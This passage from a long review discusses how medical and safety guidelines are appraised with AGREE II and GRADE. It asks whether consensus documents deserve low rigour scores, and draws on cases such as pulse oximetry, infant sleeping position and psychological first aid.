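| | Guidelines on medical AI | 19 | 44.1% (mean) |
| | Standards on medical AI | 3 | 18.2% (mean) |
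| Wilson and colleagues | Consensus-based dental documents | 5 | 33% (mean) |
| | Evidence-based dental documents | 2 | 92% (mean) |
| Kowalski and colleagues | NICE rapid guidelines | 9 | 91% (median) |
| | WHO rapid guidelines | 8 | 71% (median) |
| | CDC rapid guidelines | 17 | 10% (median) |

### What explains the low scores

A document may score low for rigour because its panel never searched for studies, searched but didn't say so, or had nothing to find. A lack of evidence is the easiest explanation to test, since panels writing about the same subject have much the same research available. Five of the documents on pregnant workers deal with radiation, and their scores for rigour range from 7 to 72 per cent. The dental documents range from 3 to 93 per cent. The comparison is rough because the panels wrote in different years and for different readers, but a shortage of studies can't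 by itself explain differences of that size.

A panel can score 50 per cent without any points for its search or evidence, so any document that scores lower must have lost points on work that doesn't require studies, such as explaining how the panel reached its recommendations or planning an update. This applies to all 27 documents that Lupia and colleagues judged poor. The researchers usually criticised the 22 that scored below 30 per cent for not describing the limits of the literature or how the panel formulated its recommendations. They faulted only ten documents for not describing a search.

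Missing searches probably matter more in oncology. Only 6 of the 34 consensus statements documented a systematic review, compared with 56 of the 67 guidelines, a difference of 66 percentage points. If documenting a review raised items 7 and 8 from 1 to 7, it would add 25 points to a document's score and account for about 16 of the 32 points between the two groups. If it also raised items 9 and 12 by as much, it would account for the whole gap. Real ratings seldom differ that much, so the true contribution is probably smaller. The topics differ too, because panels tend to write consensus statements where there is less research.

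AGREE II ratings cannot distinguish a panel that didn't search for evidence from one that searched but didn't report it, and Jacobs and colleagues recorded both as "no". An appraiser has to ask the panel which happened. Nuckols, Lim and colleagues took a similar approach in *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable to a Panel*, where raters of five guidelines on back, shoulder and wrist injuries used the developers' answers to questions as well as the text.

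Appraisers can tell whether a panel overlooked evidence or had none to find only if they search for studies themselves, and few appraisals include this step. *A Systematic Literature Search on Psychological First Aid*, on early support for people after a disaster or other shock, combined an AGREE II appraisal of five existing guidelines with such a search, and reported a lack of evidence on which to base guidelines. Even a panel that searched perfectly in that field would have had to rely on judgement.

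### Whether higher scores go with sounder advice

The best test of the scores would be whether people come to less harm when they follow higher-scoring documents. None of these studies measured that. Some researchers instead compared scores with the content of the recommendations, or with other experts' opinions of them.

The dental documents gave much the same advice despite their different scores. The European Federation of Periodontology, whose document scored 3 per cent for rigour, wants health professionals to include an oral examination in their regular checks of pregnant women. The Australian guide to preventive health for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, which scored 93 per cent, calls for a review of teeth and gums at the first antenatal visit. Their agreement does not prove that the advice is right, because the panels may all have drawn on the same professional habits.

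A reader can learn little about a particular recommendation from the document's score. Wilson and colleagues counted 98 recommendations, of which only two rested on a systematic assessment of evidence. The other 96 rested on expert consensus, including any from the two guidelines that scored above 90 per cent. Both are broad guidelines with a section on oral health, and their scores reflect the methods used for the whole document.

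Nuckols and colleagues asked other experts to assess highly rated guidelines. California had passed a law requiring its compensation system for injured workers to adopt a guideline, and the researchers found five that met their criteria. These scored between 81 and 88 per cent for rigour on the original AGREE tool. A panel of 11 practitioners, including surgeons, chiropractors and a physical therapist, then rated them on up to 16 topics, such as whether a patient with a back disorder should have surgery. The panellists rated each topic privately from 1 to 9, met to discuss their disagreements and rated it again. A topic counted as valid if the median rating was at least 7 and the panel was not badly split.

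The best guideline was valid on only half of the topics it covered, and the worst on 6 per cent. The two guidelines that scored 88 per cent for rigour did slightly better (50 and 43 per cent of topics valid) than the two that scored 81 per cent (40 and 36). But the worst guideline scored 83 per cent for rigour, even though one comment on it was "no evidence provided". With only five guidelines, whose rigour scores differed by at most seven points, the study was unlikely to detect a relationship between rigour and validity. It does show that experienced practitioners may reject the advice in a guideline that scores highly for rigour.

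The practitioners may have been wrong. They judged the guidelines from their own knowledge, without a new literature review, and some of them provided the treatments that the guidelines sought to limit. In effect, the study used expert consensus to check documents built on systematic reviews. This approach has some support, since Nuckols and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar panels' judgements about surgery predicted the results of later trials.

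Watine and Bunting (2008) asked the same question about guidelines on screening for bowel cancer with a test for hidden blood in the stool. They found no relation between a guideline's methodological quality and the validity of its recommendations. This is a single result from a well-studied field. In a field with few studies, a careful method might matter more because a panel has more room for error, or it might matter less because there is little evidence to apply it to.

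There is even less evidence on whether high-scoring advice lasts longer, because none of these studies tracked which recommendations later research overturned. AGREE II scores documents on whether they have a procedure for updating, but not on whether their advice is still current. In the appraisal by Lupia and colleagues, a 1977 US government guideline ranked fifth of 31 for rigour, just ahead of the same agency's 2013 guidance on lifting in pregnancy.

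## Whether it is unfair to score consensus documents this way

Consensus statements usually score well below guidelines for rigour, with averages of 25 and 57 per cent in *Appraisal of congenital heart disease guidelines and consensus*, for instance. A panel with a low score could reply that the fault lies in its subject and not in its work. The complaint has three premises:

1. Half of the eight items on rigour ask about a search for studies and the evidence it produced.
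2. For some hazards, nobody can obtain such evidence.
3. A quality score should fall only for faults that the authors could have avoided.

If all three are true, a low score for rigour is unfair to at least some panels.

### Who makes the complaint

In print, the complaint appears mainly in the limitations sections of studies that used AGREE II, and it rarely gets more than a few sentences. Brosseau, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Critical Appraisal for Non-Pharmacological Management of Osteoarthritis*, appraised 17 guidelines on treating worn joints without drugs. They object that every item in the rigour domain counts equally, and that a document gets a 1 for missing information because appraisers cannot answer "not applicable". They also warn that a high score for rigour does not ensure valid recommendations.

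Brosseau and colleagues' main example, a series of Ottawa Panel guidelines that scored only 65 per cent for rigour, is weaker than it looks. They attribute the score to a single failing, the lack of a procedure for updating, but the lowest score on one of the eight items takes off only 12.5 points. The guidelines must have lost most of the missing 35 points on other items. Any panel can also plan an update, whether or not it has studies to work with.

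*Scope, content and quality of clinical pharmacy practice guidelines* raises the issue of time and money. A panel needs far more of both to carry out a systematic review than to write clearly or disclose its interests, yet appraisers expect all three.

The fullest version of this objection comes from people who have sat on guideline committees. Chartres, Grundy and colleagues (2020), in *It's Not Smooth Sailing*, interviewed 20 people who had worked on public health guidelines for Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. One committee chair thought it inappropriate that the evidence got low grades in a field where randomised trials "were never going to be possible". The chair was discussing evidence grading rather than AGREE II, but the reasoning is the same.

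### Searching when there is nothing to find

The count of items is correct, but a panel controls how it searches for evidence even when it can't control what it finds. For example, the Belgian Red Cross trains volunteers in psychological first aid, which includes listening to disaster victims, comforting them and helping them with practical needs. It searched for evidence on which of these practices work.

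Two earlier reviews searched for little more than the phrase "psychological first aid" and its abbreviation. They screened 275 and 516 references and found no controlled studies. The Red Cross team therefore added search terms for the practice's aims, such as safety, calm and hope. *A Systematic Literature Search on Psychological First Aid* reports that this produced 11,237 references, or 10,097 without duplicates. The team read 104 of them more closely (the abstract gives 102) and found no study that met its criteria. It published its databases, search terms, selection criteria and reasons for exclusion. A guideline panel that did the same could earn full marks on items 7 and 8 of AGREE II, and readers would know that it relied on judgement because its search had found no better evidence.

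None of the five existing guidelines that the team scored with AGREE II had direct evidence that psychological first aid works, yet their scores for rigour ranged from 20 to 53 per cent. The lowest score went to an American-funded guideline whose experts borrowed findings from related fields without a systematic search. The highest went to TENTS, a European guideline whose developers reported their search and selection criteria and then ran a Delphi process.

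Even TENTS lost many points that it could have kept. None of the five guidelines reported a review by outside experts, and TENTS gave no procedure for updating. If its appraisers rated both items 1, as seems likely, full marks on them would have added 25 points, over half of what it lost, and brought it to 78 per cent. Neither an outside review nor an updating procedure requires any studies. The invented standard's score likewise rose from 50 to 87.5 per cent without new studies.

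The difficulty of gathering evidence is also easy to exaggerate. Disasters are unpredictable, and researchers who arrive during one may get in the way of relief work. But the Red Cross team also blames a lack of agreed definitions and some professionals' resistance to evidence-based practice, and people in the field could change both. Of the papers the team excluded, 73 per cent had an unsuitable design, for example because they had no comparison group or were opinion pieces. In some of these studies, researchers had presumably reached the victims and could have compared one form of help with another.

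The complaint about the work involved is stronger. One member of the Red Cross team made the initial selection from about 10,000 references, which is a lot of work for a small safety body publishing a leaflet. But a small body can run a narrower search and state its limits, or cite someone else's published search. Either would earn it some credit on items 7 and 8 and take much less work than a new review.

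### Whether blame matters to the reader

Suppose a family is selling a car whose service book burned in a house fire. The family did nothing wrong, and the car may be in perfect order. A buyer still knows less about it than about a similar car with a full record, and would be sensible to have a mechanic inspect it. It would be odd for the family to insist that the buyer ignore the missing book because the fire was an accident.

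Someone who relies on a safety document is in the buyer's position. Psychological first aid developed partly because earlier, trauma-focused methods of helping disaster victims had proved ineffective and even harmful, though the people who used them presumably meant well. A trainer choosing what to teach volunteers needs to know that the newer methods are also untested, and it makes no difference to the victims whether the people who wrote the guideline could have tested them.

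A score should fall only for avoidable faults if it is meant to judge the authors, for instance when a health ministry is deciding which panel to hire again. If it is meant to show readers how far they can check a document, it should fall whenever there is less to check. The word "quality" makes it easy to confuse the two purposes, and panels are understandably annoyed when a fact about their field is counted against their work.

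Under GRADE, recommendations with little evidence behind them are usually labelled "weak". Some of the Australian committee members also feared that policy-makers would misunderstand the word or that industries would use it to discredit the advice. One committee argued at length about how to phrase a finding of "no evidence", because readers might think that researchers had looked for harm and found none. These concerns justify careful wording but not hiding the lack of evidence, since an industry that discovered the omission later could do more damage with it.

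### The defence from implant dentistry

Faggion, Apaza and colleagues (2017) reply most directly to this complaint. In *Methodological Quality of Consensus Guidelines in Implant Dentistry*, they used AGREE II to appraise 27 consensus documents on dental implants, which scored a median of 31 per cent for rigour. They anticipate the objection that the tool is unsuitable for documents that experts write at workshops, but answer that the way these documents are written is the main reason to use it. They question how valid a document can be if nobody can audit it.

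They give four reasons for scoring consensus documents with AGREE II. The documents fit a standard definition of a clinical guideline, the AGREE II manual describes the tool as generic, and other researchers have already applied it to consensus documents. These three reasons show only that appraisers may use AGREE II in this way. The fourth and better reason is that leading figures in the field wrote these documents, so dentists will probably follow them as they would any other guideline, and calling the advice something else does not help a patient whose implant is failing.

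One of the 27 documents also shows why consensus documents should not be exempt from an audit. It deals with bone loss around implants, and its listed sponsors are five implant manufacturers. The experts may have been entirely fair to patients, but a dentist can't tell that from their agreement alone.

Still, a document that nobody can audit may contain excellent advice, as the caretaker's notice about batteries on the stairs did, so "validity" is the wrong word for what it lacks. Readers can only find out whether the advice is good by checking it themselves. The defence therefore justifies scoring consensus documents, but not treating a low score as proof of bad advice.

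Faggion and colleagues also found that some of the low scores arose because the appraisers had read only the consensus documents. Many of the workshops had commissioned systematic reviews and published them separately. When the appraisers counted those reviews as well, the median for rigour rose from 31 to 56 per cent. That slightly overstates the effect, because the two medians don't seem to cover the same set of documents. Among the 19 documents that the researchers could compare directly, the median rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The advice in these documents was the same both times, but all 19 scored higher when the reviews were counted, by between half a point and 40 points.

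An appraiser who reads only the final statement can therefore be unfair to a panel that reviewed the evidence properly. Following the manual's instruction to look for supporting documents corrects this. However, the defence is easier to make in implant dentistry, which had plenty of studies to review. The dentists' argument works well against panels that ignore evidence, but it doesn't settle how to treat panels that have none.

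### When a score becomes a verdict

Faggion and colleagues declined to say which documents dentists should use. Many other appraisers set cut-offs, and so judge a document's advice by a measure of how openly its authors worked. This practice gives defenders of consensus documents their best argument.

In *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed*, Eikermann, Holzmann and colleagues (2014) compared five appraisal tools, including AGREE II, to see whether any could support such a verdict. They used the Institute of Medicine's definition of validity, under which a guideline is valid if following it leads to the health outcomes and costs that its authors projected. None of the tools allowed a full assessment of this. Most of the questions were about whether the guideline's authors had documented each step, and in AGREE II they applied to the guideline as a whole, not to each recommendation.

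The gap matters most for consensus documents. Eikermann and colleagues point out that a properly conducted consensus process is essential when evidence is missing or conflicting, but AGREE II assesses only how that process is documented. An appraiser could give a 7 for clear methods to a panel that described in detail how its chairman persuaded everyone to adopt his view.

Appraisers still use scores to decide which guidelines to recommend or rate highly. *Summary of Evidence on Nutritional Management for Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy* had a rule against recommending any guideline that scored below 30 per cent in three or more domains, although it used a separate checklist for expert consensus. Brosseau and colleagues warn that the rigour score doesn't ensure valid recommendations, but they used a 60 per cent cut-off to classify ten of their 17 guidelines as high quality. In the rigour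 domain, a European guideline missed the cut-off with 57 per cent and an Australian one passed with 62 per cent. With two appraisers, that difference is about five rating points out of a possible 96.

The design of AGREE II is partly to blame when users misread it. Its final question is whether the appraiser would recommend the document, which its 23 items can't fully settle. A careful appraiser can answer from knowledge of the subject, but anyone who answers from the rigour score is assuming that poorly explained advice is always bad advice.

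### What counts as good evidence of harm

The people Chartres and colleagues interviewed often disagreed about whether a panel had evidence or lacked it, which the argument so far has treated as clear-cut. Sixteen had sat on committees that wrote the advice, and four had belonged to the separate groups the council hired to review the studies. The committees included physicians, toxicologists and public health researchers, many of whom saw their main job as protecting the public from harm. The reviewers were methodologists whose contract required them to apply explicit rules about which studies to accept.

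One committee member said that the reviewers had left out older studies because of their methods, but the results were strong, so the committee felt it could not dismiss the studies. A reviewer saw this kind of dispute differently, saying that experts on a committee have often done research on the topic themselves, are attached to it, and get upset when a review leaves out what they know.

A strong result can come from a real hazard or from a badly designed study, and you can't tell which from the size of the result. If a committee readmits excluded studies because they found harm, and leaves out equally weak studies that found none, it will tend to confirm what it already believed. But rules that suit drug trials can discard nearly everything researchers are able to learn about an environmental hazard. Several committee members complained that the council's methods came from clinical medicine,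 and some of the reviewers agreed that the methods fitted public health poorly.

A panel can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the weaker studies and saying how weak they are, which AGREE II allows. Item 9 assesses whether a guideline describes the strengths and limitations of its evidence, and a panel with twelve flawed observational studies can describe its evidence as well as one with twelve good trials. The Australian committees' complaint therefore applies more to GRADE, where the certainty rating does fall when the studies are observational, and should fall if they leave more room for error.

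The interviews can't show which side was right about any particular hazard, and four reviewers are too few to represent their side well. Still, the interviews cast doubt on the claim that evidence "cannot be had", which sometimes means that no studies exist and sometimes that one group of experts won't accept the existing ones. Readers can tell which is meant only if the panel reports its search and its reasons for leaving studies out.

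### Pulse oximetry

Monitoring patients under anaesthetic is an often-cited example of a safety standard that came before the evidence. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through the skin, usually on a finger. Anaesthetists adopted it widely in the 1980s. According to *Pulse Oximetry—A Perioperative Perspective* (2026), it is now a standard of care, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists requires continuous monitoring of oxygenation during anaesthesia.

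*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) found five trials with 22,992 participants in total, but the patients, comparisons and outcomes differed too much to combine. It is therefore wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that pooled trials found no benefit. Most of the evidence comes from one Danish trial of 20,802 surgical patients, in which complications occurred in 10 per cent of the patients with an oximeter and 9.4 per cent of those without. In-hospital death rates were 1.1 and 1.0 per cent respectively.

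Oximeters did help staff notice low oxygen. In the Danish trial, staff detected it in 7.9 per cent of monitored patients and only 0.4 per cent of the others, though they could have missed it in the second group. A smaller trial avoided this problem by fitting oximeters to everyone and hiding the readings for half. In the recovery room, low oxygen was between one and a half and three times less common among patients whose readings staff could see. Staff were evidently correcting it, yet monitored patients in the Danish trial had no fewer complications than the others.

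In a questionnaire during the Danish trial, 18 per cent of anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80 per cent felt more secure using one. A panel that had asked only these experts would have concluded that the device prevents serious harm. It may, but their impressions don't establish this, because an anaesthetist who corrects a low reading never finds out what would have happened otherwise.

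How much weight the negative result deserves depends on the harm in question. For complications in general, the Danish trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 9.5 to 8 per cent, so it is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. Deaths caused by anaesthesia are far rarer. The trial had only seven possible cases, three with oximeters and four without. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* notes that no trial has been large enough to detect an effect on such deaths. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 280,000 patients, more than 13 times as many as the Danish trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that oximeters halved a death rate of seven in 20,802.

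Other findings are also consistent with a benefit. *Pulse oximetry*, a review of the technique, points out that in the Danish trial the heart muscle ran short of blood less often in monitored patients. The five trials took place in Denmark and the United States, where standards of care are high, and an oximeter might prevent more harm in a hospital with fewer trained staff.

All this gives the complaint some support. The standard has a plausible mechanism and a measured effect on low oxygen, but its most important possible benefit is almost too rare to test. Better evidence is also unlikely, partly because of the standard itself. Pedersen and colleagues doubt that anyone will run another large trial, because many anaesthetists in rich countries will no longer work without an oximeter.

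But a panel writing this standard today could avoid losing marks for rigour by reporting its search, describing the five trials and their limits, and linking its recommendation to the finding that oximeters make low blood oxygen less common. It would also have to tell readers that no trial has shown that oximeters reduce deaths, which is useful to know because the 2026 review still states that oximetry reduces anaesthesia-related illness and death.

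### Infant sleeping position

Expert advice on how babies should sleep turned out much worse. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets available to British parents between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all favoured the back or the side. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share recommended laying babies on their front. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. By 1958 Spock was saying that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head.

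The reasoning was sensible, but Spock and the others extrapolated from a theory that nobody had tested. Babies who sleep on their front are more likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. When health campaigns in the early 1990s told parents to avoid the position, these deaths fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries.

Gilbert and colleagues then asked when somebody could have known of the risk. They gathered 40 studies, nearly all of which compared babies who had died with healthy babies from the same community, and combined the results in order of publication. The two studies published by 1970 gave a combined odds ratio of 2.93 for sleeping on the front rather than the back, which for a rare event means roughly three times the risk. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the true increase could have been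 slight or very large, but chance alone was an unlikely explanation.

Someone doing this review in 1970 might not have been convinced. If they had compared sleeping on the front with all other positions combined, the result would not have been statistically significant until 1986. One of the two original researchers doubted his own finding because it depended on whether he used the baby's usual position or the position the parents found the baby in. Gilbert and colleagues also already knew the answer when they chose their comparisons.

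A reviewer in 1970 would still have noticed that the evidence for the popular advice was even weaker. Parents could easily turn a baby over, so they didn't need certainty to prefer the back. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even an inconclusive review should have prompted more research. But no studies of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several investigators collected data during those years that they did not publish.

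The missing review probably led to a very large number of deaths, though nobody can count them exactly. Gilbert and colleagues estimate 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week. Their estimate, which they call crude, assumes that without the bad advice the death rate would have been the same as in the year after the British campaign. Attributing all these deaths to the missing review also assumes that a review would have changed the books soon after 1970 and that parents would have followed them.

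Individual authors gave this advice without a panel vote, and some books disagreed, so it was not a consensus statement in the strict sense. One book warned in 1966 that the danger of suffocation was too great. The case still shows what can go wrong when experts repeat one another without searching for studies. A vote among the authors in 1970 might only have made the error look more official.

It is strong evidence against exempting experts from the items on searching. A search would have found useful evidence in two small observational studies, even though an expert might have said, like the Australian chair, that proper trials were never going to be possible. Once there was reason to suspect the more dangerous position, nobody could have run a randomised trial that assigned babies to it.

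The same history supports the Australian committee members on another point. Observational studies exposed the danger, and a reviewer who accepted only randomised trials would have found no evidence against the books. Most of the evidence is still observational. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) included 54 studies, of which 43 were observational.

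Gilbert and colleagues found that putting babies to sleep on their front looked less dangerous while it was the recommended position, with an odds ratio of about 3 before the advice changed and 7 afterwards. They think this is probably because families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk to begin with, which hid part of the harm while those families were following the old advice. Popular expert advice can therefore look safer than it is, which is one more reason for a panel to describe the limits of its evidence as well as its search.

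### What remains of the complaint

A panel that searches properly, finds nothing and says so can still lose up to 12.5 points on item 12, because it has no studies to link to its recommendations. That deduction is hard to defend if the panel has stated plainly that the advice is its own opinion. The manual gives appraisers enough discretion not to make it.

The verdict "not recommended" is the more serious unfairness. People who reject a safety document still have to do something about the hazard. A disaster volunteer has to say something to a survivor, and an employer has to decide whether a pregnant worker may lift a box. Without the document, they will probably rely on habit or a colleague's opinion, which nobody has appraised. A low score for rigour is a good reason to look for a better document or to check the advice independently. If there is no better document, the low score alone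 doesn't show that people would be safer without the advice.

If AGREE II had existed in 1970, an appraiser could have given Spock's book a very low score for rigour, and parents would have learned that he offered no evidence for laying a baby on its front. The appraiser would also have had to give a low score to any book that recommended the back with equally little support.

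## How guideline makers label recommendations that lack evidence

A score for rigour covers a whole document, but readers usually want to know what supports a particular recommendation. Many guideline makers print a label beside each one, such as "Level C" or "strong recommendation, low certainty evidence". They disagree about how to label a recommendation based mainly on the panel's own judgement, and some common labels make that basis hard to see.

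### Expert opinion at the bottom of the ranking

Older labels rank evidence by type of study. *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* traces the pyramid of evidence to a 1992 article that launched the modern evidence-based medicine movement. The article urged doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning about how the body works. Randomised trials are usually at the top of the pyramid, and many rankings put expert opinion at the bottom.

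The bottom level often includes studies as well as expert consensus. In the European Society of Cardiology's system, Level C covers expert consensus, small studies, retrospective studies and registries. A doctor who reads "Level C" can't tell whether the advice is based only on the panel's agreement or on an analysis of thousands of patients' records.

Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2024), in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*, examined 66 guidelines and found that 32 allowed expert opinion. Sixteen of these used a ranking that puts opinion on the same level as weak studies, and only one of those 16 explained in each recommendation which of the two it had relied on. The 32 guidelines contained 1,465 recommendations, of which 448 (about 30 per cent) rested on expert opinion or on an evidence level that included it. The share resting on opinion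 alone is probably lower, but readers can't calculate it from the labels.

*What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* reports a higher share, 907 of 2,390 recommendations, though it covers only guidelines that used the term "expert opinion". The guidelines gave no reason for the label in 91 per cent of cases. When they cited evidence, it most often came from studies of a different question, some of them randomised trials. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether useful research supports a recommendation.

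### How GRADE rates certainty

GRADE has no level for expert opinion. Its developers regard opinion as the interpretation of evidence, which every panel has to do, so a GRADE panel rates the evidence behind the opinion. A cardiologist who recommends a drug is giving an opinion whether the recommendation is based on reading a large trial or on treating three patients.

The panel takes each important outcome in turn, such as death or a serious side effect, and rates its certainty about the estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists five reasons to lower the rating:

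- The studies have weaknesses that could bias their results.
- Their results conflict.
- They deal with different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Their estimates are imprecise.
- Researchers have probably left some results unpublished.

There are also three reasons to raise it: a large effect, a greater effect at higher doses, and signs that any remaining bias has hidden part of the effect.

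Under GRADE, the evidence on infant sleeping position starts with a low rating because most of the studies were observational. A panel could reasonably raise the rating to moderate or high, even without a trial. The increase in risk from front sleeping was large, and studies from the years when experts still recommended front sleeping probably understated it.

The overall certainty rating is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. If a drug clearly relieves pain but nobody knows whether it causes strokes, the overall certainty is low.

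### Why strength is a separate judgement

After rating the evidence, the panel decides how strongly to recommend an option. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all fully informed people would make the same choice. A weak, or conditional, recommendation implies that most would but a minority would not. The panel considers the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, the cost, and whether people can follow the advice. A panel that is sure of the effects may therefore still make a weak recommendation, for example for chemotherapy that prolongs life a little but has severe side effects.

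A strong recommendation based on weak evidence is normally a mistake, because a panel that doesn't know what a treatment does can hardly be confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. In 2000 an international panel recommended azathioprine and corticosteroids for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without systematically reviewing the literature or rating the evidence. Rochwerg, Schünemann and Raghu (2016) report in *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that later randomised trials showed the treatment to be harmful. A label of "very low certainty" would have warned doctors in 2000 that the panel didn't know whether the drugs worked, although it could not have revealed the harm.

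### When weak evidence can justify strong advice

The GRADE working group accepts strong recommendations based on weak evidence in five situations. As *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* notes, two of them support recommending an option and three support advising against one. A panel may strongly recommend an option if:

- weak evidence suggests that it helps in a life-threatening situation; or
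- weak evidence suggests that it works as well as the alternative, and good evidence shows that it is less harmful or cheaper.

A panel may strongly advise against an option if:

- its benefit is uncertain but its harm or high cost is not;
- good evidence shows that it works no better than the alternative, and weak evidence suggests that it is more harmful; or
- its benefits are modest, and weak evidence suggests that it might do catastrophic harm.

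*Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* illustrates the life-threatening case with a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. Doctors should give plasma or vitamin K to help the blood clot, even though the evidence is weak. For catastrophic harm, the working group's example is testosterone treatment for men who have or are at risk of prostate cancer. According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, in all five situations the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong.

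*Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines* (Schünemann, Hill and colleagues, 2007) describes how a World Health Organization (WHO) panel gave strong advice in 2006 on drugs for H5N1 bird flu, although all its evidence was of very low quality. Doctors needed guidance, and the panel had reports on small numbers of patients, laboratory research, and trials on seasonal flu. Of its 27 recommendations, 15 were strong, and 11 of those advised against an intervention. The panel strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for people with the disease because they were at high risk of dying, had no alternative treatment, and seemed unlikely to suffer serious side effects. It had to vote on this recommendation, mainly because nobody could be sure that the drug did more good than harm. One member abstained and another voted for a weak recommendation.

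Panels also make strong recommendations on weak evidence outside the five situations. *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015) reports that many such WHO recommendations were inconsistent with GRADE guidance. A strong recommendation labelled "low certainty" may therefore reflect either a careful judgement about a possible catastrophe or only the panel's enthusiasm, and readers need the panel's reasons to tell which.

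### Good practice statements

A panel using GRADE can also issue a good practice statement, which is a recommendation without a certainty rating. These statements are for advice whose benefits so obviously outweigh its harms that reviewing the evidence would waste time, such as cleaning the skin with antiseptic before an injection. One test is to state the alternative and see whether it sounds absurd. The working group wants panels to use these statements sparingly, because judging what is obvious is subjective.

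Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, describes panels that find the evidence too weak for the strong recommendation they wanted to make, so they publish the same advice as a good practice statement. This misuse gives readers the firm wording without the low evidence rating that should have made them cautious. Panels also make the opposite mistake, and Norris cites research which found that 18 per cent of WHO's strong recommendations based on weak evidence should have been good practice statements.

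The wording of a label can also confuse readers. *From evidence to action* is a guideline for treating stroke patients who fail to notice one side of their surroundings. The Italian panel that wrote it found no studies comparing the available treatments for two of its four questions, so it answered them with "indications for good clinical practice", based on its members' experience and unanimous agreement. The panel explained this openly, but a doctor who saw only the label might think the advice was too obvious to need evidence.

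Norris proposes replacing good practice statements with labels that show the source of each piece of advice, such as systematic reviews, scientific fundamentals, practical experience, ethics and human rights, or professional norms. The advice not to jump out of an aeroplane without a parachute would count as scientific fundamentals because it follows from gravity and air resistance. This label would suit many safety rules, though Norris says the whole scheme still needs testing.

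She also criticises how GRADE handles a chain of evidence. Suppose a gas is known to be poisonous above a certain concentration, a common type of leak produces this concentration in a closed bedroom, and an alarm reliably wakes people in time. Even if the evidence for each link is excellent, a GRADE panel will usually treat it as indirect and rate it low if nobody has compared homes with and without the alarm. This is a weakness for safety standards, which often depend on such chains.

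### Collecting expert evidence

When published studies are missing, a panel can collect its experts' observations, such as the children's doctor's record of bath accidents. The panel behind *Clinical management guidelines for Friedreich ataxia*, a rare disease of the nervous system, used a structured form for this. When it expected little published evidence on a topic, the clinicians working on that topic first filled in the form separately, describing what they had observed. If their answers differed widely, the panel invited all its expert authors to fill it in. Working separately matters because a junior doctor who has just heard a professor's answer may remember her own patients differently.

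*A rapid advice guideline for the diagnosis and treatment of 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2020), an early COVID-19 guideline from Wuhan, shows how expert evidence can go wrong. The panel had good reason to ask the staff of Zhongnan Hospital, because the hospital had diagnosed 170 patients with the new disease by 29 January 2020 and there were hardly any studies. It collected the staff's experience through interviews and group surveys. Under the panel's own rule, evidence counted as high quality if more than 70 per cent of the frontline clinicians at the meeting agreed on it.

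In the same guideline's grading table, "high quality" otherwise means randomised trials without important limitations or overwhelming observational evidence. The 70 per cent rule therefore put a vote among clinicians in the same category as a large trial. The clinicians had also seen many of the same patients over a few weeks, so their agreement added less than it would have if they had worked in separate hospitals. Under this rule, a vote by the lung specialists who supported azathioprine in 2000 could have counted as high-quality evidence for a harmful treatment. The panel could have accurately reported that the certainty was very low and that most of the clinicians agreed.

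### How many organisations use expert opinion

The figure of 66 per cent for organisations that use expert opinion comes from *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines* (Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos, 2025), but it includes every methods manual that mentions expert opinion. Nagavci and colleagues looked for the manuals of 473 medical organisations and found 98, of which 65 mentioned it. In 47 of the manuals, or 48 per cent of all 98, panels may use expert opinion to fill gaps in the evidence. In another five it helps panels interpret evidence, and the other 13 don't make its role clear.

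Fifty-two of the manuals used the GRADE rating system, and 22 of these (42 per cent) still let panels fill gaps in the evidence with expert opinion. These organisations evidently need a category that GRADE lacks. Nagavci and colleagues found that "expert opinion" could mean clinical experience, indirect evidence, weak studies, reasoning from mechanisms or systematically collected expert evidence. They therefore regard expert evidence as one form of expert opinion, whereas Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman want to keep the two separate. This disagreement matters less to readers than whether the label shows which of the five the panel used.

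### The Semmelweis Framework

The Semmelweis Framework, which Nagavci and colleagues published in July 2026, is an attempt to provide such a label. A panel first reviews the evidence in the usual way and rates it with GRADE where possible. It then puts each recommendation in one of four classes, depending on what mainly supports it, and the class determines the recommendation's wording.

| Class | Main support | Verb | Label |
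|---|---|---|---|
| I | Comparative studies of the question itself | "recommend" or "suggest" | direct evidence |
| II | Comparative studies of a related question | "recommend" or "suggest" | indirect evidence |
| III | Studies of a group of people with no comparison group | "consider", or exceptionally "suggest" | non-comparative evidence |
| IV | Case reports, case series, mechanisms or the panel's experience | "consider" | based on expert judgement |

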